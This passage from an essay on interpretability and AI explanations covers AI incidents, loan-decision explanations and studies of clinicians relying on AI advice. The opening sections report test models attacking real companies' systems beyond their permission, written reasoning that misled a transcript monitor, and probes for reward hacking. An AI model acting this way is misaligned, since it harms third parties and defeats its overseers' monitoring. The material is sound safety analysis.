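The most informative experiment involved editing the transcript, which required no access to activations. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 always dropped its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Less direct evidence changed what the model wrote without changing its actions. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's recent actions seem to have led it to continue.

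In the third incident, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference. When the researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those remaining runs it only viewed pages. A direct instruction from the operator stopped it completely. A developer who knew only that both models had attacked real companies might have tried the same fix for both.

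These experiments could not settle whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it left out of its reasoning. Reading the model's activations addressed that question but gave only a weak answer, and no remedy seems to have depended on it. Anthropic found its most useful lead by comparing versions of the model. It had left some training tasks out of Mythos 5, including impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because employees found the version without them more usable. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

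The work on activations was therefore not clearly actionable by Orgad and colleagues' definition. It supported the decision to stop taking Claude's account of its beliefs at face value, but the experiments with fresh copies and edited transcripts had already given good reason for that. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than activations because its researchers have more experience interpreting text. This preference is reasonable, though written reasoning misled them in July.

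### Monitors that don't rely on the model's account

The incidents are stronger evidence for using activations to detect misbehaviour than for using them to explain it afterwards. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, would have caught the three attacks. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the written claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

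Removing the reasoning is a simple fix, but it would have failed on the research model, where the monitor caught the attack only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. Monitors need other evidence when a model's reasoning is misleading and its actions look ordinary.

A probe could provide it. Anthropic scored its cyberattack classifiers with a probe on the models' actions alone, and they flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three transcripts. But these classifiers are meant to stop all hacking, including the exercises testers set, so Anthropic leaves them off during such tests. It is much easier to detect that a model is hacking than to detect that it has gone beyond its permission.

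Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is closer to what a tester needs. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies it and built probes to detect that signal. The company introduces the work with the attack on Hugging Face. Henry warns that such probes may fail against agents that know about them. Bailey and colleagues made a probe miss everything it was meant to catch, but only with access to the probe or control over the model's training.

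In the priorities update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools from this translation research, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

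The figures for Mythos 5 help explain why. A monitor could have raised an alarm whenever the internet was real according to a description of an activation but simulated according to the written reasoning. It would have had 44 chances to stop the attack, and one would have been enough. But in most tests the internet is simulated. If the monitor gave a false alarm on only 0.1% of actions, independently each time, it would interrupt about a fifth of harmless runs with 234 such actions. Staff could check those alarms by hand, so the monitor would be useful as a second check, but using it as the first would take a lot of staff time. Amodei had wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and his company's team was still a long way from that in December 2026.

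### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. Anyone can show the transcript's evidence to another model and ask whether it looks real, but repeating the activation measurements requires Mythos 5's weights. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations instead. This could show what the text suggests to a language model, but not whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it didn't write down.

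Outsiders could investigate a good deal without the weights if developers let them run the model from any point in a transcript. This access is enough for the experiments with edited evidence and reminders. The Decoder reports that METR wants it for future investigations, along with complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to search the training data for similar behaviour, none of which involves reading activations.

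The developer also controls what outsiders may publish. OpenAI allowed METR to print only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the speed of AI research, not the incidents. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check how it reached them. METR has also agreed to investigate the Claude incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

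Interpretability researchers now work inside OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. The review could not have finished by early December.

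Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Goodfire has the right expertise, but its independence is open to question. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the summer's breaches. Because OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire, Goodfire has a reason not to embarrass it. Goodfire also has money from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, which could bias it against OpenAI.

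OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not query the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, so Goodfire could not have examined it even with full employee access. Outsiders can study the internals of the models involved in an incident only if the developer keeps a working copy of each one.

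## Explaining a refused loan to the bank and to the applicant

An applicant who is refused a loan has even less access to the bank's model than an outside assessor does, and can't run it. They want to know whether the bank made a mistake and what they could do to get the loan. The bank wants to know whether its model is sound and legal, and what its staff should tell the applicant. Companies often use Shapley values, a form of feature attribution, to answer all of these questions.

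### Sharing out a low score

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. One applicant has large debts and a short credit history, and scores 30. To find out how much each fact contributed, an analyst needs to know how the model would score the applicant without one or both of them. Most models can't score an applicant with missing information, so the analyst's software fills the gaps with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores.

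| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 70 |
| The debt only | 55 |
| The short credit history only | 60 |
| Both | 30 |

Together the two facts lower the score by 40 points, but the debt's share depends on the order in which the model learns them. If the debt comes first, the score falls from 70 to 55, a drop of 15. If it comes after the credit history, the score falls from 60 to 30, a drop of 30. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

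debt = (−15 − 30) / 2 = −22.5

history = (−10 − 25) / 2 = −17.5

The two values add up to −40, the whole difference. With n facts, the value for fact i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S runs through every set of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in it, and v(S) is the model's score when it is given only those facts. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. In the loan example, this fraction is always one half.

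The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It is the only division that meets a short list of conditions, for example that the shares add up to the total and that players who always contribute equally get equal shares. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* that the work of calculating the shares exactly grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Twenty facts can be combined into more than a million sets, so packages such as SHAP usually approximate the shares.

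The bank can use this result to check the model. About 56% of this applicant's lost points came from debt and 44% from credit history, which is what an experienced lender would expect. If most of the lost points had come from the applicant's age or postcode, the bank would have a reason to investigate the model before using it again.

### What the applicant could change

Paying off the debt would add 30 points, not the 22.5 that the applicant might infer from its Shapley value of −22.5. In the table, the debt alone lowers the score by 15 points and the short history alone lowers it by 10. Another 15 points are lost only when the model is given both facts. The Shapley value splits these equally, 7.5 to each, but removing either fact would restore all 15. Similarly, adding the history's 17.5 points back to the score of 30 gives 47.5, which is still a refusal, but the model's actual score without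 the history is 55, which is an approval.

Even the 55 is an average over other people's credit histories, so it doesn't predict the one history this applicant will have. An article in ACM Queue warns against the closely related mistake of reading SHAP's scores as slopes, and so expecting the output to change in proportion to an input. SHAP doesn't guarantee that proportionality.

A counterfactual explanation answers the applicant's question more directly. It describes a similar application that the model would have approved. Bhatt and colleagues define it as the solution to a search problem:

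find the **c** that minimises d(**x**, **c**), subject to f(**c**) ≠ f(**x**)

Here **x** is the real application, **c** is the altered one, f is the model's decision and d measures how far apart the two applications are. Suppose the applicant owes €12,000. The bank lowers this figure in steps of €1,000, keeping everything else the same, and finds that the score first reaches 50 at €6,000. The bank can then tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had owed €6,000.

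Choosing d is difficult because somebody has to decide whether €6,000 less debt is a bigger or smaller change than two more years of credit history, and the answer differs between applicants. An unrestricted search may also return impossible changes, such as being ten years younger. One healthcare organisation that Bhatt and colleagues studied dealt with this by letting experts set limits on what could change. Even a sensible counterfactual describes a past decision. By the time the applicant has paid off €6,000, they may have lost their savings or the bank may have retrained its model.

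An applicant who suspects a mistake may be better off with the Shapley values. A counterfactual includes only the facts that need to change, so it could leave out a credit history that belongs to someone else with the same name. The Shapley values list every fact's contribution, so they would at least show that the credit history had mattered, and the applicant could ask to see the record.

### Who sees the explanations

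In practice, applicants have seldom received either kind of explanation. Bhatt and colleagues asked about 30 people from about 20 organisations how they used explanations, and also interviewed about 20 data scientists who did not yet use them. Feature attribution was the most common method, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main users were engineers checking their own models. Of the eight uses the paper lists in detail, five were for engineers, one each for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none for customers.

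One company in the study supplied explanations to lenders. Before a model went into use, risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values to check that it relied on the same facts a person would. Loan officers could also see the values. The company hoped to show them to applicants eventually but had not yet done so.

Organisations held back from giving customers explanations partly because the explanations often disagreed with experts' judgement. An engineer can use such a disagreement to find a fault in the model, but a customer just gets a strange explanation. Slow computation was another obstacle. An insurance company wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers, and used influence functions to find the past cases that most affected each price. The calculation took too long, and it kept selecting the same very unusual drivers, who strongly affected everyone's price but were not similar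 to the drivers being priced.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that explanations have several audiences within a bank. Sales staff were often keener than the customer to know why the bank had refused a loan, because they wanted to turn the refusal into an approval, so they needed something like a counterfactual. Legal and compliance staff wanted to know early on what each input meant and why using it was lawful. Some data scientists satisfied them with a written document before any model existed.

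The data scientists had their own doubts about the tools. One who worked in banking called LIME "highly volatile" because its results varied widely between runs. SHAP was more consistent, but the data scientist still regarded its output as only an estimate.

Even people who build models may misread the explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned over $50,000. The researchers had deliberately damaged the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model learned to associate being 38 with a high income. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd. One wrote that the chart "clearly shows it... makes sense". On average the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of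 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them falsified charts, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but was about as willing to put it into use. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not, and several justified their rating with an explanation built around whatever the chart showed.

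These studies are now six or seven years old. The review of responsible AI in industry and the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, both from 2026, suggest that the tools have since spread more than the practice of checking them. But both cover people who produce or use explanations at work, so they don't show whether customers who are refused loans now get better explanations.

### What the law gives the applicant

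Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract makes the automated decision necessary. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, explains that in those cases the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision. In the ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

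Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the Court explained what this means, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post on the case.

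According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result "could in particular be appropriate". Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not make sense of it.

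In the loan example, the Shapley values would show which facts mattered, and the counterfactual would show how different data could have changed the result. The Court encouraged counterfactual explanations but did not require them. The requirement to explain the procedure "actually" applied may be more demanding, because a lender that explains its model with a rough approximation could have trouble showing that it has described that procedure.

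The ruling also limits the common excuse that the information is a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about someone. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a loan officer who looks at a score and then decides. But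 it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may therefore be limited.

It is not entirely clear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, until 2 December 2027. The reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it already applies.

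However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A lender could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems, which includes credit assessment, and that lawmakers did not postpone the Article itself. Until someone with authority settles the question, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint about a fully automated refusal.

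In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to the specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. But the official commentary on the regulation does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and it suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. "Too much debt" and "short credit history" would probably be enough. Such a list is closer to a ranking by Shapley value than to a counterfactual, because it does not tell the applicant how much debt to pay off.

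None of these laws requires interpretability research. A lender that uses a simple points system can find its reasons by arithmetic. Under the US commentary, for example, it may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. The laws create a demand for explanation methods only because lenders choose models that nobody can read, and may well then need a tool such as SHAP to find their reasons.

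### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders should not make that choice. Her 2019 argument covers decisions with serious consequences, such as those about credit, bail and medical treatment. Her main objection, as Kaur and colleagues summarise it, is that an explanation added afterwards may not faithfully represent what the model does. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation matches for only 90% of refused applicants, the other 10% get a false account of why they were refused, and neither they nor the bank can easily tell which applicants are affected.

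The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Hong and colleagues state as common knowledge that black-box models, whose workings people can't follow, perform better in many cases. The loan example shows how a readable model could fall behind. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(debt) + f₂(history) + …

Anyone can look at an additive model's curve for debt and see how many points a given debt takes off the score. But if the model took off 15 points for the debt and 10 for the history, the applicant would score 45, compared with 30 from the complex model. If people with both problems default much more often than people with one, the additive model will score them too high. A bank that lent at 40 and above would then wrongly approve this loan.

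The developer can fix this by adding a term for the pair, which people can read as a small table. This works for a few pairs, but 40 inputs form 780 pairs, and a model with that many tables is no longer easy to read.

In at least some tests, readable models are about as accurate as black boxes. Kaur and colleagues trained a readable additive model and a widely used black-box model on the same census data. The additive model was right for 90.7% of people and the black box for 90.4%. A 2018 competition involving the credit-scoring company FICO provided a test closer to lending. Teams were supposed to build a black box that predicted who would repay a home equity loan, and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

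Both tests used tables of facts that already mean something to people, such as age or the number of late payments. Rudin's claim is strongest for this kind of data, which most loan applications contain. The results don't carry over to a bank that wants to use the text of customers' emails. Even with tables, if a black box were one percentage point more accurate, a bank with 100,000 applications a year would make 1,000 fewer wrong decisions, including some refusals of people who would have repaid. Rudin's proposal allows for such differences because it would rule out a black box only where a readable model performs as well, which a bank can check by building both.

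People can also overlook faults in a readable model. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people using the additive model read its charts more accurately and with less effort than people using SHAP read theirs. But the data scientist who accepted that 38-year-olds are rich was looking at an additive model, where the fault was visible as a spike in the curve.

Developers can also make a complex model follow a few simple rules. A head of machine learning told Hong and colleagues that her team could guarantee that a higher test score would never count against someone. A bank could similarly guarantee that owing less never lowers an applicant's score, other things being equal. The applicant would then know that paying off debt can't lower their score, but not how much it would help. The curves of a readable model would also show how much it would help, but publishing them would make the system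 easier to game.

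## Explanations for doctors and other people who use AI advice

A doctor who gets a suggested diagnosis from an AI system is in a stronger position than a refused loan applicant, because the doctor can reject the suggestion. An explanation is supposed to help the doctor notice when the AI's reasons are bad, before a patient gets the wrong treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers have tested many times whether people make better decisions when they see an explanation.

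### Accuracy, reliance and trust

The obvious measure is accuracy, or how often people are right after seeing the advice. But a good AI raises the accuracy of people who follow it blindly, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether they judged the advice well. Researchers therefore often record a person's own answer before showing the AI's, and look at the cases where the two differ:

adoption of correct advice = switches to the AI's answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

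resistance to wrong advice = own answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on adoption of correct advice and 0% on resistance to wrong advice, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. An explanation that helps people judge advice should raise one of these rates without lowering the other.

Many studies ask people how much they trust the system, which is easier. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This doesn't mean that people should trust the systems more, or that they act in line with the trust they report. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice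 but relied on it anyway.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

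The first two cases came without advice, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. Six others came with an AI model's ratings for the three diseases. The model was a normal one in three of these, and in the other three the researchers had deliberately biased it, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. According to the medical news site MDedge, the remaining case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations with the AI's ratings, while the other 231 saw only the ratings. The explanations were saliency maps, which are heatmaps laid over the X-rays.

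| AI advice | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Normal model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only about two points. This improvement was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps might therefore help somewhat, but even at the top of that range, clinicians using them would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

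Clinicians should have been able to spot the bias from the heatmaps. When the model was really estimating age, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs that are irrelevant to pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour pointed out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a collarbone has to work out that the model was estimating the patient's age.

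With the normal model, accuracy rose by 4.4 points with heatmaps and 2.9 points without them. The confidence intervals for these gains overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that the heatmaps helped. The cases were written descriptions, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. A clinician with a real patient might look more carefully or have less time to look.

### House prices and teams with an AI

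Heatmaps are explanations after the fact, so a defender of readable models could say that the clinicians needed a readable model instead. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by asking people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers varied how many facts about the apartment the model used and whether people could see its calculation, but kept its predictions the same. They measured whether people could predict the model's output, how far people departed from its advice and whether they noticed its mistakes.

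People who saw a simple calculation were better at predicting the model's output, so they had understood it, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see the calculation were also worse than those who couldn't at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed a weakness in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than either the people or the best team of person and AI. People would have done best by copying the AI, so any explanation that made them copy it more often looked helpful. Bansal and colleagues instead chose three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that a team could do better than either member alone if the person knew when to overrule the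 AI.

The teams benefited from the AI, but adding explanations did not increase the benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong.

### The average effect

The newest meta-analysis gives a small positive answer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where people choose between set options. Because the studies used different scales, Haag converted their results to a standardised difference:

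standardised difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that benefit came from the advice, since they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations, based on about 7,700 participants. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would beat a random person with advice alone about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean explanations had no effect.

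Even 0.09 may be too high. The difference was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in studies with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero. Some studies had a high risk because, for instance, they did not report how they had assigned people to groups. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer quite significant.

Newer experiments have given similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working on visual puzzles saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. When the AI's answer was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI's answer was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%.

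These averages come mostly from brief tasks with a fixed set of answers. They don't show what happens when a doctor uses the same system for years and learns how it tends to behave.

### Why wrong advice becomes more convincing

Explanations can make people more accurate without improving their judgement of AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance (following good advice or overriding bad advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was right, people followed it 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. The effect was not reliably different when the AI was wrong, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

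For example, suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an explanation makes people accept an extra 5% of its suggestions, good and bad alike. They accept four more good suggestions and one more bad one, so overall they get three more cases right. If the AI is right half the time, they gain nothing. If it is right in only 30 cases, they get two more cases wrong. Such an explanation does no more than a label that reads "Follow the AI", and it does the most harm when the AI is least accurate.

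*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the form of an explanation mattered more than its content. In the study, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the suggestion. This explanation appeared as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text, all with the same information.

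When the AI disagreed with them, people who read a text explanation had about 6.5 times the odds of changing their mind as people given no explanation, though the estimate is very uncertain (the interval runs from 2 to 22). Highlighting had no significant effect. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%). People with experience of AI switched in 36.9% of cases when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right, so they were misled less often but also rejected about half of the good advice.

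Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions and did the subgroup analysis afterwards, so the subgroup figures are at most suggestive. Orgad and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance, but Haag's meta-analysis is much better evidence for this.

AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries an assistant called CORA, which answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after reading CORA's answer and judging whether the cited sources supported it. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong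 ones.

| | Physician thought a source supported CORA | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to look at the sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But when CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. That is a small sample, and nobody saw CORA's answers without the sources, so the citations may not be why physicians gave up their correct answers. Wrong answers that appear to have a source may be more plausible than other wrong answers.

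An explanation can also be dishonest. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A developer who selects explanations by how convincing users find them may therefore favor deceptive ones.

### The cost of checking

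An explanation can expose a mistake only if somebody reads it, and many people don't. Participants in a study by Spillner and colleagues spent less than five seconds on their final choice in 45% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who passed an ordinary attention test missed it.

People who decided quickly were at least as accurate as those who took longer, so carelessness alone doesn't explain this. People spent about half as much time on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own choice, and the hidden instruction was in a case where the two always matched. Someone who already agrees with the advice has little reason to study the argument for it. This is a problem when the person and the AI have made the same mistake, because the explanation then gets the least attention.

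Checking an explanation can also take as much work as the original task. To decide whether a heatmap highlights the right part of a lung, a clinician has to read the X-ray, and after reading it carefully may no longer need the heatmap. Explanations should be more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm, as when an AI assistant points to the one line in a long medical record that rules out a drug.

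### An answer to another question

Haag suggests another cause, based on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when the form of the information matches the task. A counterfactual, for instance, suits an applicant who wants to know what to change. It doesn't much help a doctor who is choosing between two diagnoses and wants to know whether the suggested one is right, because it shows only which change to the X-ray would have altered the suggestion. In the meta-analysis, counterfactuals made no difference to performance (−0.02), while feature attribution had a small positive effect (0.11).

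The gap between these figures is not statistically significant, so they don't confirm the theory. Haag argues that the type of explanation is too coarse a category, since the same type may suit one task and not another. Herm found that people classified medical images more accurately and with less effort when the explanation showed why the model had chosen an answer than when it showed how the whole model worked. But Bauer and colleagues found that explanations of the "why" kind sometimes made people's investment decisions worse, by changing how much weight they gave to each fact.

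Orgad and colleagues make a similar complaint about medical images. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, but has to work that out alone from a map of active pixels. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of saliency maps, found benefits less often when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. This suggests that the maps are more useful to developers studying a model than to doctors diagnosing a patient. The review also found that the accuracy of the AI strongly affected the results, while the design of the explanation had surprisingly little influence.

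### Designs that helped

Explanations have helped some groups of clinicians. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who saw which features of the image had led to the advice were more accurate than those who saw general examples of what the model looks for. The paper also describes a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts.

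Inexperienced people have more to gain from an explanation but are also less able to notice when it is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, who tested several explanation formats, including text written by language models. The explanations made members of the public more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians resisted its wrong advice better. Whether a hospital should give explanations to its junior doctors may therefore depend mostly on how often the AI is wrong.

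Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that explain the system to them. Asking people for their own answer first is a remedy of the first kind, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. A hospital that chose software based on doctors' preferences could therefore end up with the less safe design.

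Cognitive forcing may also make people stubborn. In the student experiment, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it after seeing the AI's. This protects them from bad advice but makes them reject some good advice.

A developer can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Some worked alone, some saw all of the AI's predictions, and some saw all except a set of potentially harmful ones that the researchers withheld. Withholding these predictions reduced the damage from over-reliance overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. An explanation meant to prevent over-reliance should have to work better than this method, which requires no explanation.

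Feedback may matter as much as any of these designs. Spillner and colleagues did not tell participants whether each answer was right, so participants could not learn when the explanations were misleading. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should pay much more attention to this kind of learning.

### What chatbot users could see

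Most people who take advice from AI get it from a chatbot, and the explanation they see is the chatbot's own account of its reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that these accounts encourage people to defer to the chatbot, but acknowledges that the evidence outside medicine is still largely anecdotal. Interpretability researchers have tried to give users information that doesn't depend on what the chatbot says about itself.

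*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the activations of an open language model contain information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers built a dashboard that sits beside the chat and shows the model's guesses about these traits as the conversation goes on. The user can also change a guess, which changes how the model responds. Someone asking for career advice could switch the model's guess about their gender and see whether it recommends different jobs.

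In a user study, people liked seeing the model's guesses. The dashboard helped them expose biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control. Exposing bias is useful because a user who finds it can correct the guess or disregard the advice. A sense of control is closer to stated trust, and people can have it without making better decisions. A user could also correct a wrong guess by stating the facts in the chat, but only if they knew the model had made one.

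The dashboard was a prototype, and it is unclear whether any commercial chat service offers one like it. ChatGPT lets users read and delete the notes it has saved about them, but those notes don't show what the model infers from the way someone writes.

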